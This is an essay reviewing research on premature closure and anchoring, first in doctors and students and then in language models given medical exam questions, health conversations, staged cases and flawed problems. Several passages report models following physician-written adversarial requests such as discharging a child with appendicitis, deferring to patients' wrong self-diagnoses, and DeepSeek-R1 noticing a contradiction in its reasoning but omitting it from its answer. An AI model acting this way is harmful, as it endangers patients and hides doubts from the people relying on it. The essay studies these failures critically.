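The same group studied the misreading of signs in *Believing is seeing* (LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002) and then looked for a remedy. In *Limiting the playing field* (2004), LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues taught ten diagnoses to students who were new to electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. The students then reported every feature they could see on new traces, each with a tentative diagnosis that was either correct or a plausible alternative. For some traces they knew the answer was one of three named diagnoses, and for others that it could be any of the ten. The researchers hoped that the short list would keep the alternatives in mind and so weaken the suggestion. The short list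 made no difference, and the suggestion strongly influenced what students reported in both conditions.

LeBlanc had already seen something similar in the photograph experiment. Students who considered five possible diagnoses rated the leading one at 5.56 out of 7 on average, slightly higher than the 5.26 from students who had heard only that one. LeBlanc's explanation was that weak alternatives made the leading diagnosis look better. But the alternatives in the electrocardiogram study were highly plausible, so their weakness can't be the whole explanation for why showing people other diagnoses doesn't reliably undo a wrong hint.

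### The note that comes with an x-ray

The doctor who requests an x-ray often attaches a note with the patient's symptoms and a tentative diagnosis, and the radiologist has to decide whether to read it before looking at the film. *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1992) reviews earlier experiments on these notes. In most of them, radiologists detected more real abnormalities when they had the extra information, sometimes with slightly more false alarms. One study found no difference in accuracy.

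A weakness of these experiments was that the information always agreed with the patient's true condition, so a radiologist could score better just by believing the note, without seeing anything more on the film.

Norman and colleagues therefore varied the clinical note independently of the child's actual condition. They gave 50 chest x-rays of children to four expert radiologists. Some of the children had bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways, and the rest were healthy. The important films were the 26 ambiguous ones. Two radiologists read each of these with a note listing fever, cough and rapid breathing, and the other two read it with a note describing a well child who needed a routine check before surgery. The radiologists marked five signs of bronchiolitis as present, equivocal or absent.

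The radiologists reported about half a sign more per film with the note about illness than with the note about a well child. The increase was concentrated in films of healthy children, on which they reported the five signs 28% of the time on average with the illness note and 14% with the well-child note. On films of children who had bronchiolitis, the figures were 32% and 34%. The illness note therefore did not improve detection of real disease, and the radiologists distinguished sick children from healthy ones better with the well-child note.

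This is the reverse of the result with the photographs, but it's less certain than the percentages make it seem. The contrast between sick and healthy children was statistically significant when the researchers analysed the signs separately, but not when they analysed the total per film. The experiment also didn't include films without a note, so it's unclear whether the illness note added false signs or the other note removed them. It does show that a note of a few words changed which signs leading specialists reported. In a further experiment, four first-year radiology residents were about as susceptible.

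Radiologists' judgments of individual signs can also be biased without a suggested diagnosis. In another part of the study, three experts read the same 50 films twice, a week apart, with no note and no request for a diagnosis. On 25 occasions, an expert changed their mind about four of the five signs between readings. In 20 of these cases, all four changes went the same way, towards illness or towards health. If the experts had judged each sign independently, this would have happened about three times. They had apparently formed an overall impression of each film and judged the doubtful signs to match it.

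Norman and colleagues don't regard this as bad practice. Notes are normally accurate, and a faint shadow is more likely to matter in a feverish child than in a well one, so there is good reason to let the note influence the radiologist's diagnosis. But if the doctor who wrote the note then treats the signs in the radiologist's report as independent confirmation, the fever and cough count twice, just as the biopsy could in the case of the man with the brain tumour.

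### Suggestions before the doctor has a theory

A hint may help more if it comes before the doctor has settled on a diagnosis. Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015) tested this in Greece in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, using the same method as an earlier British trial. In the British trial, 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking for whatever information they wanted. One group first saw a list of possible diagnoses, averaging 17 per patient. A second group gave a diagnosis and then saw a list of the diagnoses they had not yet ruled out. A third group saw no list.

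The early list raised accuracy from 63% to 69%. With the late list, accuracy was 65%, which was not reliably better than with no list. The Greek doctors also made more accurate diagnoses when they saw suggestions before gathering information.

These results fit premature closure, since a doctor who has already settled on an answer may have little use for a list of alternatives. But results with early and late lists differed by only four percentage points, and the researchers compared each with no list rather than with each other. The early list also always contained the correct diagnosis, so it gave away part of the answer, as the options in a multiple-choice question do. A list that sometimes omitted the correct diagnosis might help less.

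A list of suggested diagnoses can also reassure doctors who should doubt themselves. In later online experiments by the same group, doctors were less likely to change their first diagnosis when the list included it than when the researchers left it out. But leaving it out was no better than giving no list, so it is still unclear what caused the improvement in the earlier trials.

### Knowing something without being able to recall it

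Memory research offers one explanation of how an expert can fail to think of something familiar. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguish available information, which is stored in memory, from accessible information, which a person can retrieve under the current conditions.

Researchers read lists of words to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area, giving the name of the category before each word or group of words, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". Half of the students then wrote down the words they remembered on blank numbered lines. The other half used answer sheets printed with the category names. The longest lists had 48 words. When each of those words came from a different category, students who were given the category names recalled about 35 words, and students who weren't recalled about 16.

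Until then, both groups had heard the same words under the same conditions, and neither knew what kind of test was coming. The students without category names must therefore have had many more words in memory than they wrote down. When they took a second test with the names in front of them, they scored higher on almost every list, though never quite as high as the students who had the names from the start.

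Guessing explains very little of this. Students given the category names wrote down more wrong words as well as more right ones, so the names probably made them more willing to answer when unsure. On one 24-word list, they averaged 2.6 wrong words from the listed categories, compared with 1.2 for students without the names. They also got 1.7 more words right, but Tulving and Pearlstone calculated that lucky guesses would account for only about 0.16 of those.

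The category names helped students remember categories they would otherwise have missed, but didn't help them recall more words from categories they had already thought of. In the lists with two or four words per category, students who remembered anything from a category recalled 2.32 of its words on average, with or without the names.

A disease name may work similarly for a clinician, by bringing back a group of signs that belong together. This fits LeBlanc's students, who listed more signs when they had the disease in mind but could judge a named sign without it. The comparison is loose, because Tulving and Pearlstone's students had to recall words they could no longer see, while the clinicians were looking at the photograph. A clinician may see a puffy eyelid but fail to recall why it is worth mentioning.

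People can also overlook things they clearly know how to recognize. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, researchers asked 24 radiologists to search scans for lung nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last case. The gorilla went unseen by 83% of the radiologists. This is a harsher test than spotting a sign of disease, because they weren't looking for gorillas, but lack of knowledge can't explain why they missed it.

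Hannah and Brooks checked directly whether people who followed a wrong suggestion knew enough to identify the animal correctly. They taught 126 people to recognise four species of imaginary animal from line drawings. Each species had three typical features, such as a spotted tail or four legs, and an animal belonged to a species if it had at least two of them. Participants identified the training animals with over 90% accuracy before and after the main test.

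In that test, every animal had two features of its own species and one borrowed from another. Before participants classified an animal, the experimenter asked how likely it was to belong to a particular species, naming either the right one or the one the borrowed feature came from. Participants who said afterwards that they had relied on particular features chose the wrong species 18% of the time when the question had named the right one and 28% when it had named the wrong one. Those who said they had counted features chose the wrong species 5% and 9% of the time. Participants chose their own method, so the experiment doesn't show that teaching others to count features would protect them from a wrong suggestion.

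The drawings were clear, the participants were in no hurry, and they could still name the training animals after the test. Their extra errors came from being asked about the wrong animal, and knowing the species better would have done little to prevent them.

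## Early commitment in language models and how it spreads

The people in Hannah and Brooks's experiment always had a right answer available. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) instead deleted the correct option from medical exam questions and tested whether five language models would decline to choose another. They define premature closure in a model as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", which means answering, giving specific advice or going along with an unsafe request when it would be safer to ask for more information, abstain, send the patient for urgent care or refuse.

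This is broader than the medical definition, because a model that answers a single exam question may not have settled on anything and cannot gather more information. Whether an experiment shows closure in the medical sense therefore depends on what the model could have done instead of answering.

### Answering when no answer is right

Handler and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of US medical licensing exams, and removed the correct option from half of them. They did the same with 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They told the models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose a wrong option on 55% to 81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53% to 82% of the altered AfriMed-QA questions.

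The researchers then added a safety prompt requiring each model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model answered when it should have abstained, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the safety prompt. The last two columns cover conversations, where the safety prompt was worded differently.

| Model | AfriMed-QA, altered questions | MedQA, altered questions | Adversarial requests | Health conversations |
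|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 → 47 | 64 → 42 | 74 → 54 | 21 → 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82 → 66 | 81 → 65 | 59 → 51 | 25 → 19 |
| Grok 3 | 73 → 34 | 75 → 29 | 90 → 76 | 24 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 → 45 | 55 → 48 | 77 → 62 | 34 → 28 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74 → 48 | 78 → 53 | 91 → 82 | 45 → 38 |

On the exam questions, the safety rule reduced false answers from about 70% to 48% on average across the five models, all of which now have successors. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right, so part of its improvement came from abstaining more often in general. The other four models lost only about one percentage point on the intact questions. This suggests that they could partly distinguish the altered questions from the intact ones, but did not act on the difference until the prompt included the rule.

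These false answers are a real failing, but they don't fit premature closure well. Exam questions nearly always have a right answer, so a model trained on them may pick the closest option without forming a firm diagnosis. The study also didn't give the altered questions to doctors, who might do the same.

### Advice without enough information

The conversations come closer to the medical meaning, because a model can ask the patient for more information. Handler and colleagues used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written marking criteria. In 181 of these, important details were missing but nothing suggested danger. The models answered without asking for the details in 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of these cases. In another 180 conversations, details were missing and the situation was potentially urgent. The failure rate in these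 was 5% to 36%.

The two rates measure different failures. In the low-risk conversations, a model failed if it answered without seeking clarification. In the urgent ones, it failed if it gave advice without directing the patient to the right level of care, so it could pass without asking anything. The contrast therefore shows that the models respond to signs of danger much more reliably than to missing information, but not that they investigate urgent cases more thoroughly.

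Even the low-risk failures don't all look like closure. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors without further context. Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes, some interim advice, and a recommendation for follow-up care. A doctor who lists several possible causes has kept the diagnosis open, yet the researchers present this reply as a representative case of premature closure. The ordinary prompt had also asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which does little to encourage questions.

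Physicians wrote the 191 adversarial requests to draw out unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. In those cases the model followed an unsafe instruction despite having the right diagnosis, so the error was not premature closure.

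The safety prompt lowered the failure rate by 4 to 8 points in the ordinary conversations and by 9 to 20 points on the adversarial requests, where every model still failed more than half the time. It did not make the models noticeably more hesitant in conversations that already contained enough information. GPT-5.4 judged all the replies, including its own. The second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the models tested, and it agreed with GPT-5.4 fairly well (kappa 0.69).

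### Cases that unfold in stages

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, make the stronger claim that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where a physician would keep several diagnoses in mind. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 textbook cases, each presented in stages from the first symptoms to treatment. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis (the list of diseases worth considering) more than 80% of the time.

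The second figure depends heavily on the scoring. Models had to select all the answers that applied, and a response earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists ten diseases and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10) and fail the other 80%. Overall accuracy in the study was between 0.81 and 0.90. After adjusting for other factors, Rao and colleagues estimated that accuracy was about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, which is a clear weakness but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

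The scoring also can't show that the models narrowed to single answers, because selecting too many diseases counted as a failure too. The models couldn't end the search early, since each received the next batch of findings whatever it had answered. The researchers had also switched off optional reasoning settings. By contrast, a model did better than physicians at early diagnosis in a study by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science* (2026), as summarised by the medical information service epocrates. In 76 emergency cases, the model identified the correct or nearly correct diagnosis at first assessment 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians.

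*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer in which the models had to search for information themselves. Each case had three rounds: the first visit, the first week in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request one item of information per turn before it gave its diagnosis and treatment plan. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 68% overall.

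The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the third. Several requested just one or two items in that round and never saw genetic results that mattered for treatment. This suggests that the models cut their search short, but they may have asked for less partly because earlier requests had failed. Only 59% of all requests produced any information. The rest were invalid, too imprecise or too early, and the test ended a case after too many wrong requests.

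The study also reports that early mistakes tended to last. Of 323 diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right in the first round, 66% were still not fully right in the third. But 51% of the 307 diagnoses that were correct at first also ended up wrong or partly right, mostly because by the third round a model had to name the exact subtype and risk group as well as the disease. In one case, most models correctly updated their diagnosis from a bone marrow disorder to leukaemia but received only partial credit. This stricter standard probably also kept some early mistakes from counting as corrected.

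Some models corrected themselves much more often than others. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial mistakes, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Braitsch and colleagues list premature closure, anchoring and satisfaction of search among the dominant failures. But they found errors of any kind in only 89 of the 1,008 pieces of written reasoning they examined, so the drop in requests is better evidence of closure than these labels are.

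### Stopping before the evidence is in

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to premature closure in the strict sense. The researchers turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each. After every finding, the model either waited for the next one or chose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other models had marked where the findings first ruled out every diagnosis but the correct one, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. An answer before that point counts as premature even if it is right.

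In this design, unlike in the exam questions, the model names a diagnosis before all the evidence has arrived and gives up the chance to see the rest.

The researchers report how often seven of the nine models answered early with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before replying. Without thinking, the rates ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 99% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was right only 11% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten options, so it's doubtful that it had formed a diagnosis at all. Models that usually waited but still answered too early in a substantial minority of cases, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B (37%), provide better evidence.

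Norman's objection about doctors also applies to models, which might answer early because they don't know enough to see what is missing. Feng and colleagues tested this by rerunning the cases each model had answered early and blocking any answer until the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy on those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. Ignorance can't explain the mistakes that disappeared, because the models could use the decisive findings once they had to wait for them. The block is useful as a test but not as a remedy, because it works only if someone already knows when the evidence is sufficient.

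Thinking raised the share of early answers to between 94% and nearly 100% in all seven models, and Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. Longer reasoning also did little good in a much smaller study, Jo (2026), *Committed Before Reasoning*. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies, with or without thinking. Signals inside the network pointed towards "walk" before the answer appeared, even in five of six replies that ended with "drive". The study covers only one question and one small model. Because there was nothing further to look up, the result concerns poor reasoning rather than an abandoned search.

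Not every model commits to an answer early. In a later comparison, Feng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, which answered early in only 11% of cases but never answered in 60%. Its accuracy was 34%, because cases without an answer counted as failures. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of false answers on Handler's exam questions. Although these are different models, the contrast suggests that how early a model commits depends a good deal on the form of the task. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that all the models tested often corrected themselves when they held off answering as a case unfolded.

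In the study by Smyth and colleagues, the reviewing agents that left files unread also stopped while evidence was still available, but they may not have settled on a conclusion before stopping.

### Searching on without changing the answer

A model can also keep investigating and still hold to a wrong answer. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven models simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. A model could raise, lower or block any gene and see the effect on three visible traits. After experimenting, it had to name the fault and then propose a change to restore the organism to health.

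The models were better at fixing the organisms than at identifying their faults. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus identified the fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%. The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.

Models that ran more experiments did better, just as the models in the cancer study that obtained more information scored higher. But when a model ran more experiments than usual for that model, it reached a correct diagnosis in 26% of sessions, compared with 29% of its other sessions. This suggests that the models' errors were not simply a result of stopping too soon. The link in the cancer study may also reflect better models asking for more information, rather than a benefit from asking.

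The models had usually seen the evidence they needed for a correct diagnosis. Because Gogleva and colleagues built the organisms, they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from another plausible one. Where such experiments existed, the models ran at least one in 91% of sessions, and then ran a median of 16 more. Only 30% of those sessions ended with the correct diagnosis. In one session, the agent tested a suspected gene in three ways, and each result counted against it. The agent then ran another 14 experiments and still concluded that the gene was at fault.

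To find where the reasoning failed, the researchers showed the models complete records of earlier sessions. When the record came with two possible faults and the results expected from each, the models chose the correct fault 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, accuracy fell to 51% to 74%. So the models could find the decisive result in a long record, but often couldn't work out what result each explanation implied. This failure resembles the inadequate diagnostic skills that Braun and colleagues found in medical students, rather than premature closure.

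Newer models show a similar pattern when debugging software. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reports of 120 real failures in large distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. The agents had to identify the code responsible. GPT-6 Astra did best, naming the right files 86% of the time and the right blocks of code 73% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 close behind. The researchers describe a recurring "tunnel vision", in which an agent commits to a plausible explanation near the symptom and rarely recovers. In one case, the failure report emphasised how the servers vote on decisions, and agents often narrowed their search to the folder that handles voting, which excluded the fault in the folder above it.

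The main figure behind this claim is weaker evidence than the example. Jiang and colleagues found that only 26 of 124 runs ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent had opened. Of those 26 runs, 9 succeeded (35%), compared with 71 of the 98 runs that ended in one of the first two files (72%). Staying with the first idea was usually right, as it often is for doctors. To show tunnel vision, the researchers would need to count the runs in which an agent kept its first idea despite evidence against it. The count also relies heavily on older models, since 103 of the 124 runs used OpenCode, an agent program that the main comparison paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini.

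Similarity between a model's internal states across repeated runs can show that an agent has settled, but not that it has settled too soon. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a search agent built on Llama-3.1-70B, an older open-weight model, ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the model's internal states at the fourth step. The more alike those states were, the less the runs varied in length (a correlation of −0.35). But the states were about as similar on questions that the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right, and much of the similarity came from runs that had retrieved the same documents.

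### Taking over someone else's opinion

A wrong conclusion can also come from the person using the model, much as a note that says "vasculitis" can mislead the next doctor. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated patients who had already diagnosed themselves. GPT-4o-Mini played the patient in all 1,273 cases, each based on a MedQA question. In the ordinary version, the patient described the illness neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed in a plausible wrong answer and stressed the details that supported it, but still disclosed the rest. After three exchanges, the model under test chose one of four answers.

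| Model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

The stronger models lost less accuracy, and all six are now old, so current models may lose less. Zuo and colleagues also note that more than a third of every model's errors matched the patient's belief. This is weak evidence of conformity, because with three wrong options a third of random errors would match, and the researchers had deliberately picked the most misleading option as the patient's belief. The fall in accuracy is much stronger evidence, since the medical facts were the same in both versions.

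Prompts that warned the models about biased patients helped little, but having a second model, o1-mini, diagnose from the finished conversation raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. The conversation therefore still contained enough information for a correct diagnosis. It's less clear that o1-mini did better because it had taken no part in the conversation. OpenAI designed it for step-by-step reasoning, so it may have been better at diagnosis anyway.

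A colleague's confidence can have a similar effect. The Radiological Society of North America's article *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a test of ten models on 400 radiology exam questions. When a confident, expert-sounding but misleading statement accompanied the question, mean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 63.7% on text questions and from 59.5% to 14.6% on questions with images. Each question had four options, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. The models scored below that on the image questions, which means the statement led them to wrong answers. Telling the models to look for misleading cues, or showing them an example, recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

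Neither experiment shows premature closure, because a model that defers to a colleague may not have formed its own diagnosis, and the radiology models had no further evidence to request. Like the experiments that gave clinicians a suggested diagnosis, both show only one step of diagnostic momentum. Feng and colleagues found that such an influence can last. When they added a strongly misleading finding early in a case, the models still gave more weight to the wrong diagnosis after receiving all the original evidence.

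### Corrections that change only part of the answer

An early mistake can also keep affecting a model's output after someone has pointed it out. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, describe a user who asks an assistant to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant takes this to mean a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads as though it were written to impress a board.

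Lin and colleagues tested this with 290 short writing, planning and coding tasks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each task combined an ambiguous request with the user's clarification, and the information was the same in either order. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 42.8% of tasks when the ambiguous part came first and 50.0% when the clarification came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 45.7% and 55.4%. They accept that some of the difference could come from a more general sensitivity to order.

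The models did not always act on corrections they acknowledged. In the coding tasks, they acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but revised their work accordingly only 86.4% of the time. The gap was 3.1 points in planning, and in writing the models revised more often than they acknowledged. Code may be harder to correct because an early assumption can shape many parts of a program, while a writer can often fix one sentence without changing the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the results, including its own, so a gap of a few points is only suggestive.

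In a small test, telling the models to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed every trace of the old interpretation that the judge could detect. But this instruction is a strong hint, because the models learn from it that their earlier work rests on a mistake.

The closest match to diagnostic momentum came when the researchers had a model summarise conversations that were still ambiguous. In 62.5% of the summaries, the model presented an open question as fact, just as "provisional vasculitis" became "vasculitis" in the patient's notes. Only 5% of the summaries adopted the interpretation that later proved wrong, so most of the harm came from hiding the doubt. Working from summaries instead of the full conversation raised the success rate from 43.2% to 48.7%, but left more traces of the outdated interpretation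 in the final work. These were short conversations with a single model, so they don't show whether certainty keeps growing when one model passes its summary to another.

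## Experiments comparing prompted recognition with unprompted discovery

Telling a model to discard its earlier assumptions only helps if someone already knows they were wrong. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, found a similar dependence in leading models of the time. The models struggled to find logical mistakes in a piece of reasoning, even clear-cut ones, but their results improved on all five reasoning tasks when the researchers told them where the mistake was. The researchers concluded that the models could correct mistakes but couldn't find them.

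The models in that experiment learned both that a mistake existed and where it was, so the result can't show which of the two helped. A target hint gives only the location, which separates the two. Zhang and colleagues used one in their November 2026 study of figures that contradict the text.

### Mentioning a figure without checking it

Six models received the pages of 31 manuscripts as images and had to write a thorough, critical peer review of each. The prompt also told them, "Do not assume the paper contains an error." In one manuscript, the caption of a diagram says that the third of three setups takes text as input, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it. A reader has to compare the caption with the diagram to notice the mismatch.

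| How far the review got | Share of 1,445 reviews |
|---|---|
| Didn't mention the flawed figure | 39.4% |
| Mentioned it without a concern | 34.2% |
| Raised a concern that graders didn't accept as the documented conflict | 23.2% |
| Diagnosed the documented conflict, according to the graders | 3.3% |

The third row probably overstates how often the models criticised the figure. A review counted as raising a concern if a sentence that named the figure also contained a question or a word such as "not" or "unclear".

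Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted reviews. The other models often discussed the flawed figure but almost never found the conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned the figure in 76% of its 241 reviews but diagnosed the conflict in only two. GPT-5 mini mentioned it in 73% and never diagnosed the conflict.

Ten of the 47 accepted reviews concerned a single manuscript, and its supposed contradiction is doubtful. A table in the manuscript counts how often a search procedure selected each option, while a figure shows how well the options performed after training. The table and figure rank the options differently, but they measure different things. Without this manuscript, the overall rate falls from 3.3% to 2.7%.

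The researchers also tried drawing attention to the flawed figure by putting a border around it in some reviews. In others, they put the border around an unrelated figure. Models diagnosed the conflict about one percentage point more often when the border was around the flawed figure, a smaller difference than the variation between identical runs.

### Naming the figure and asking for a check

In a separate controlled run, each model reviewed each manuscript once under each condition, which gave 186 reviews per condition. The researchers varied whether they named the flawed figure and its page, and whether they asked for a check. When they asked for a check without naming a figure, they told the model to compare every figure and table with its caption and the rest of the paper, and to report any contradiction. When they asked for a check and named the figure, they told the model to say whether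 that figure was consistent with the rest of the paper.

| | Figure not named | Figure named |
|---|---|---|
| **No request to check** | 4.3% (8 reviews) | 20.4% (38 reviews) |
| **Request to check** | 7.0% (13 reviews) | 17.2% (32 reviews) |

Naming the figure raised the rate by 16 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 24) without the request and by 10 points (4 to 16) with it. The request alone raised the rate by 2.7 points (−3 to 9), so it may have helped somewhat or not at all. Adding the request when the figure was named lowered the rate by 3.2 points, which could also be due to chance.

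The request to check led to more claims of contradiction but no more diagnoses of the documented conflict. Two other models, which were not told about that conflict, read the reviews and judged whether each one claimed that two parts of the manuscript contradicted each other. They found such a claim in 22.6% of reviews written with no hint, 44.1% when the prompt named the figure, and 53.8% when it also asked for a check. This pattern looks more like a lower reporting threshold than better sensitivity.

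Other genuine contradictions seem unlikely to explain many of the extra claims, since the researchers found very few when they checked a sample of the open reviews. Models also often claimed contradictions with little basis. When they received only the text of the manuscripts, without figures, 36.0% of their reviews claimed a contradiction, but only 2.2% diagnosed the documented one.

### Which models the hint helped

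The target hint helped five of the six models, though each percentage comes from only 31 reviews.

| Model | No hint | Figure named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 0% |

Without the hint, neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5 nano diagnosed any of the 31 conflicts. With it, GPT-5.4 diagnosed six and GPT-5 nano still diagnosed none, so GPT-5 nano's difficulty went beyond choosing a figure. The two models that did best without a hint also gained the most from it. The table isn't a fair comparison between companies, because the researchers ran OpenAI's models at a low reasoning setting and the main models tested now have successors.

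Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed more than half of the conflicts when told which figure to examine. The graders' notes on near misses suggest that, with this hint, the models more often found the right element but misunderstood what was wrong with it. With no hint, the graders wrote in 78% of these notes that the review had criticised something other than the documented element, and in 10% that it had found the right element but described the wrong problem. After the researchers named the figure, these shares were 56% and 42%.

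Conflicts that appear only in a drawing were especially hard. In 20 manuscripts, the evidence was a visual detail that the text didn't describe, such as the route of an arrow or the height of a bar. Models diagnosed 1.7% of these conflicts with no hint and 15.8% when the hint named the figure. In the other 11 manuscripts, where the text also contained the evidence, the rates were 9.1% and 28.8%. The hint helped with both kinds, but most of the difficulty of reading the drawing remained.

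A real reviewer doesn't know which figure to name. When the models made their own shortlist of figures to check, they diagnosed only 4.8% of the conflicts.

### Whether lenient grading explains the gain

Two models graded the reviews, and one of them, GPT-5.4, had also written some of them. The graders didn't know which model had written a review or under what condition. A human check of a sample of the open reviews confirmed only about half of the accepted diagnoses, and nobody repeated the check for the controlled run.

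The graders may not have been equally lenient in every condition. Naming the figure raised the share of reviews that expressed a concern about it from 20% to 82%, which gave the graders many more chances to accept a criticism that was only nearly right.

This is unlikely to account for the whole gain. Suppose half of the eight reviews accepted with no hint were correct, in line with the human check. The hint would then have made no difference only if just four of the 38 reviews accepted with the figure named were correct. If half of the 38 were correct too, the true rates would be about 2% without the hint and 10% with it. The gain would be smaller in percentage points, but naming the figure would still have made a diagnosis nearly five times as likely.

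### False premises in short questions

The median manuscript in that study was 17 pages long, which leaves many things to check. Models also overlook errors in problems a few sentences long, at least when their task is to solve the problem. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) put flaws into 1,200 mathematics problems to make a test called PCBench. In one problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long and Mariah uses a quarter of a skein, but the problem also gives the amount she used as 182 yards, which is half a skein.

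Fifteen models, all now superseded, tried each flawed problem twice. The second time, the researchers added the instruction "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering", and asked the model to report any it found. On average across the models, the share of problems in which the model pointed out the flaw rose from 26% to 66%. These are six of the fifteen:

| Model | Problem alone | With the instruction |
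|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |

Of the fifteen models, o4-mini pointed out the fewest flaws unprompted but had the second-highest rate with the instruction, so testing either ability alone would have been badly misleading about the other.

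But the lower rate isn't quite a measure of unprompted discovery, because nobody had asked the models to review anything. A model may reasonably treat a school problem as a request for an answer. The instruction directed the models' attention and also changed their task, so some of the 40-point gain must come from the change in task.

Some models identified the flaw in their reasoning but did not report it. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the yarn problem returned to the contradiction several times and raised the possibility of a misprint. Its final answer gave "364 yards" for Mariah and her grandmother together and did not mention any difficulty. The models that marked repaired mechanics problems "solved" made a milder version of this mistake.

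The lengths of the answers suggest that this happened often to DeepSeek-R1. On the easy problems, its answers averaged 956 tokens (short pieces of text) when the problem was sound and 2,590 when it was flawed. With the instruction to report errors, the average for flawed problems fell to 1,014. The model seems to have tried at length to reconcile the conflicting premises, and to have stopped sooner when it was told to report errors. GPT-4o's answers grew only from 195 tokens to 219 when the problem was flawed, so it may have missed most of the flaws.

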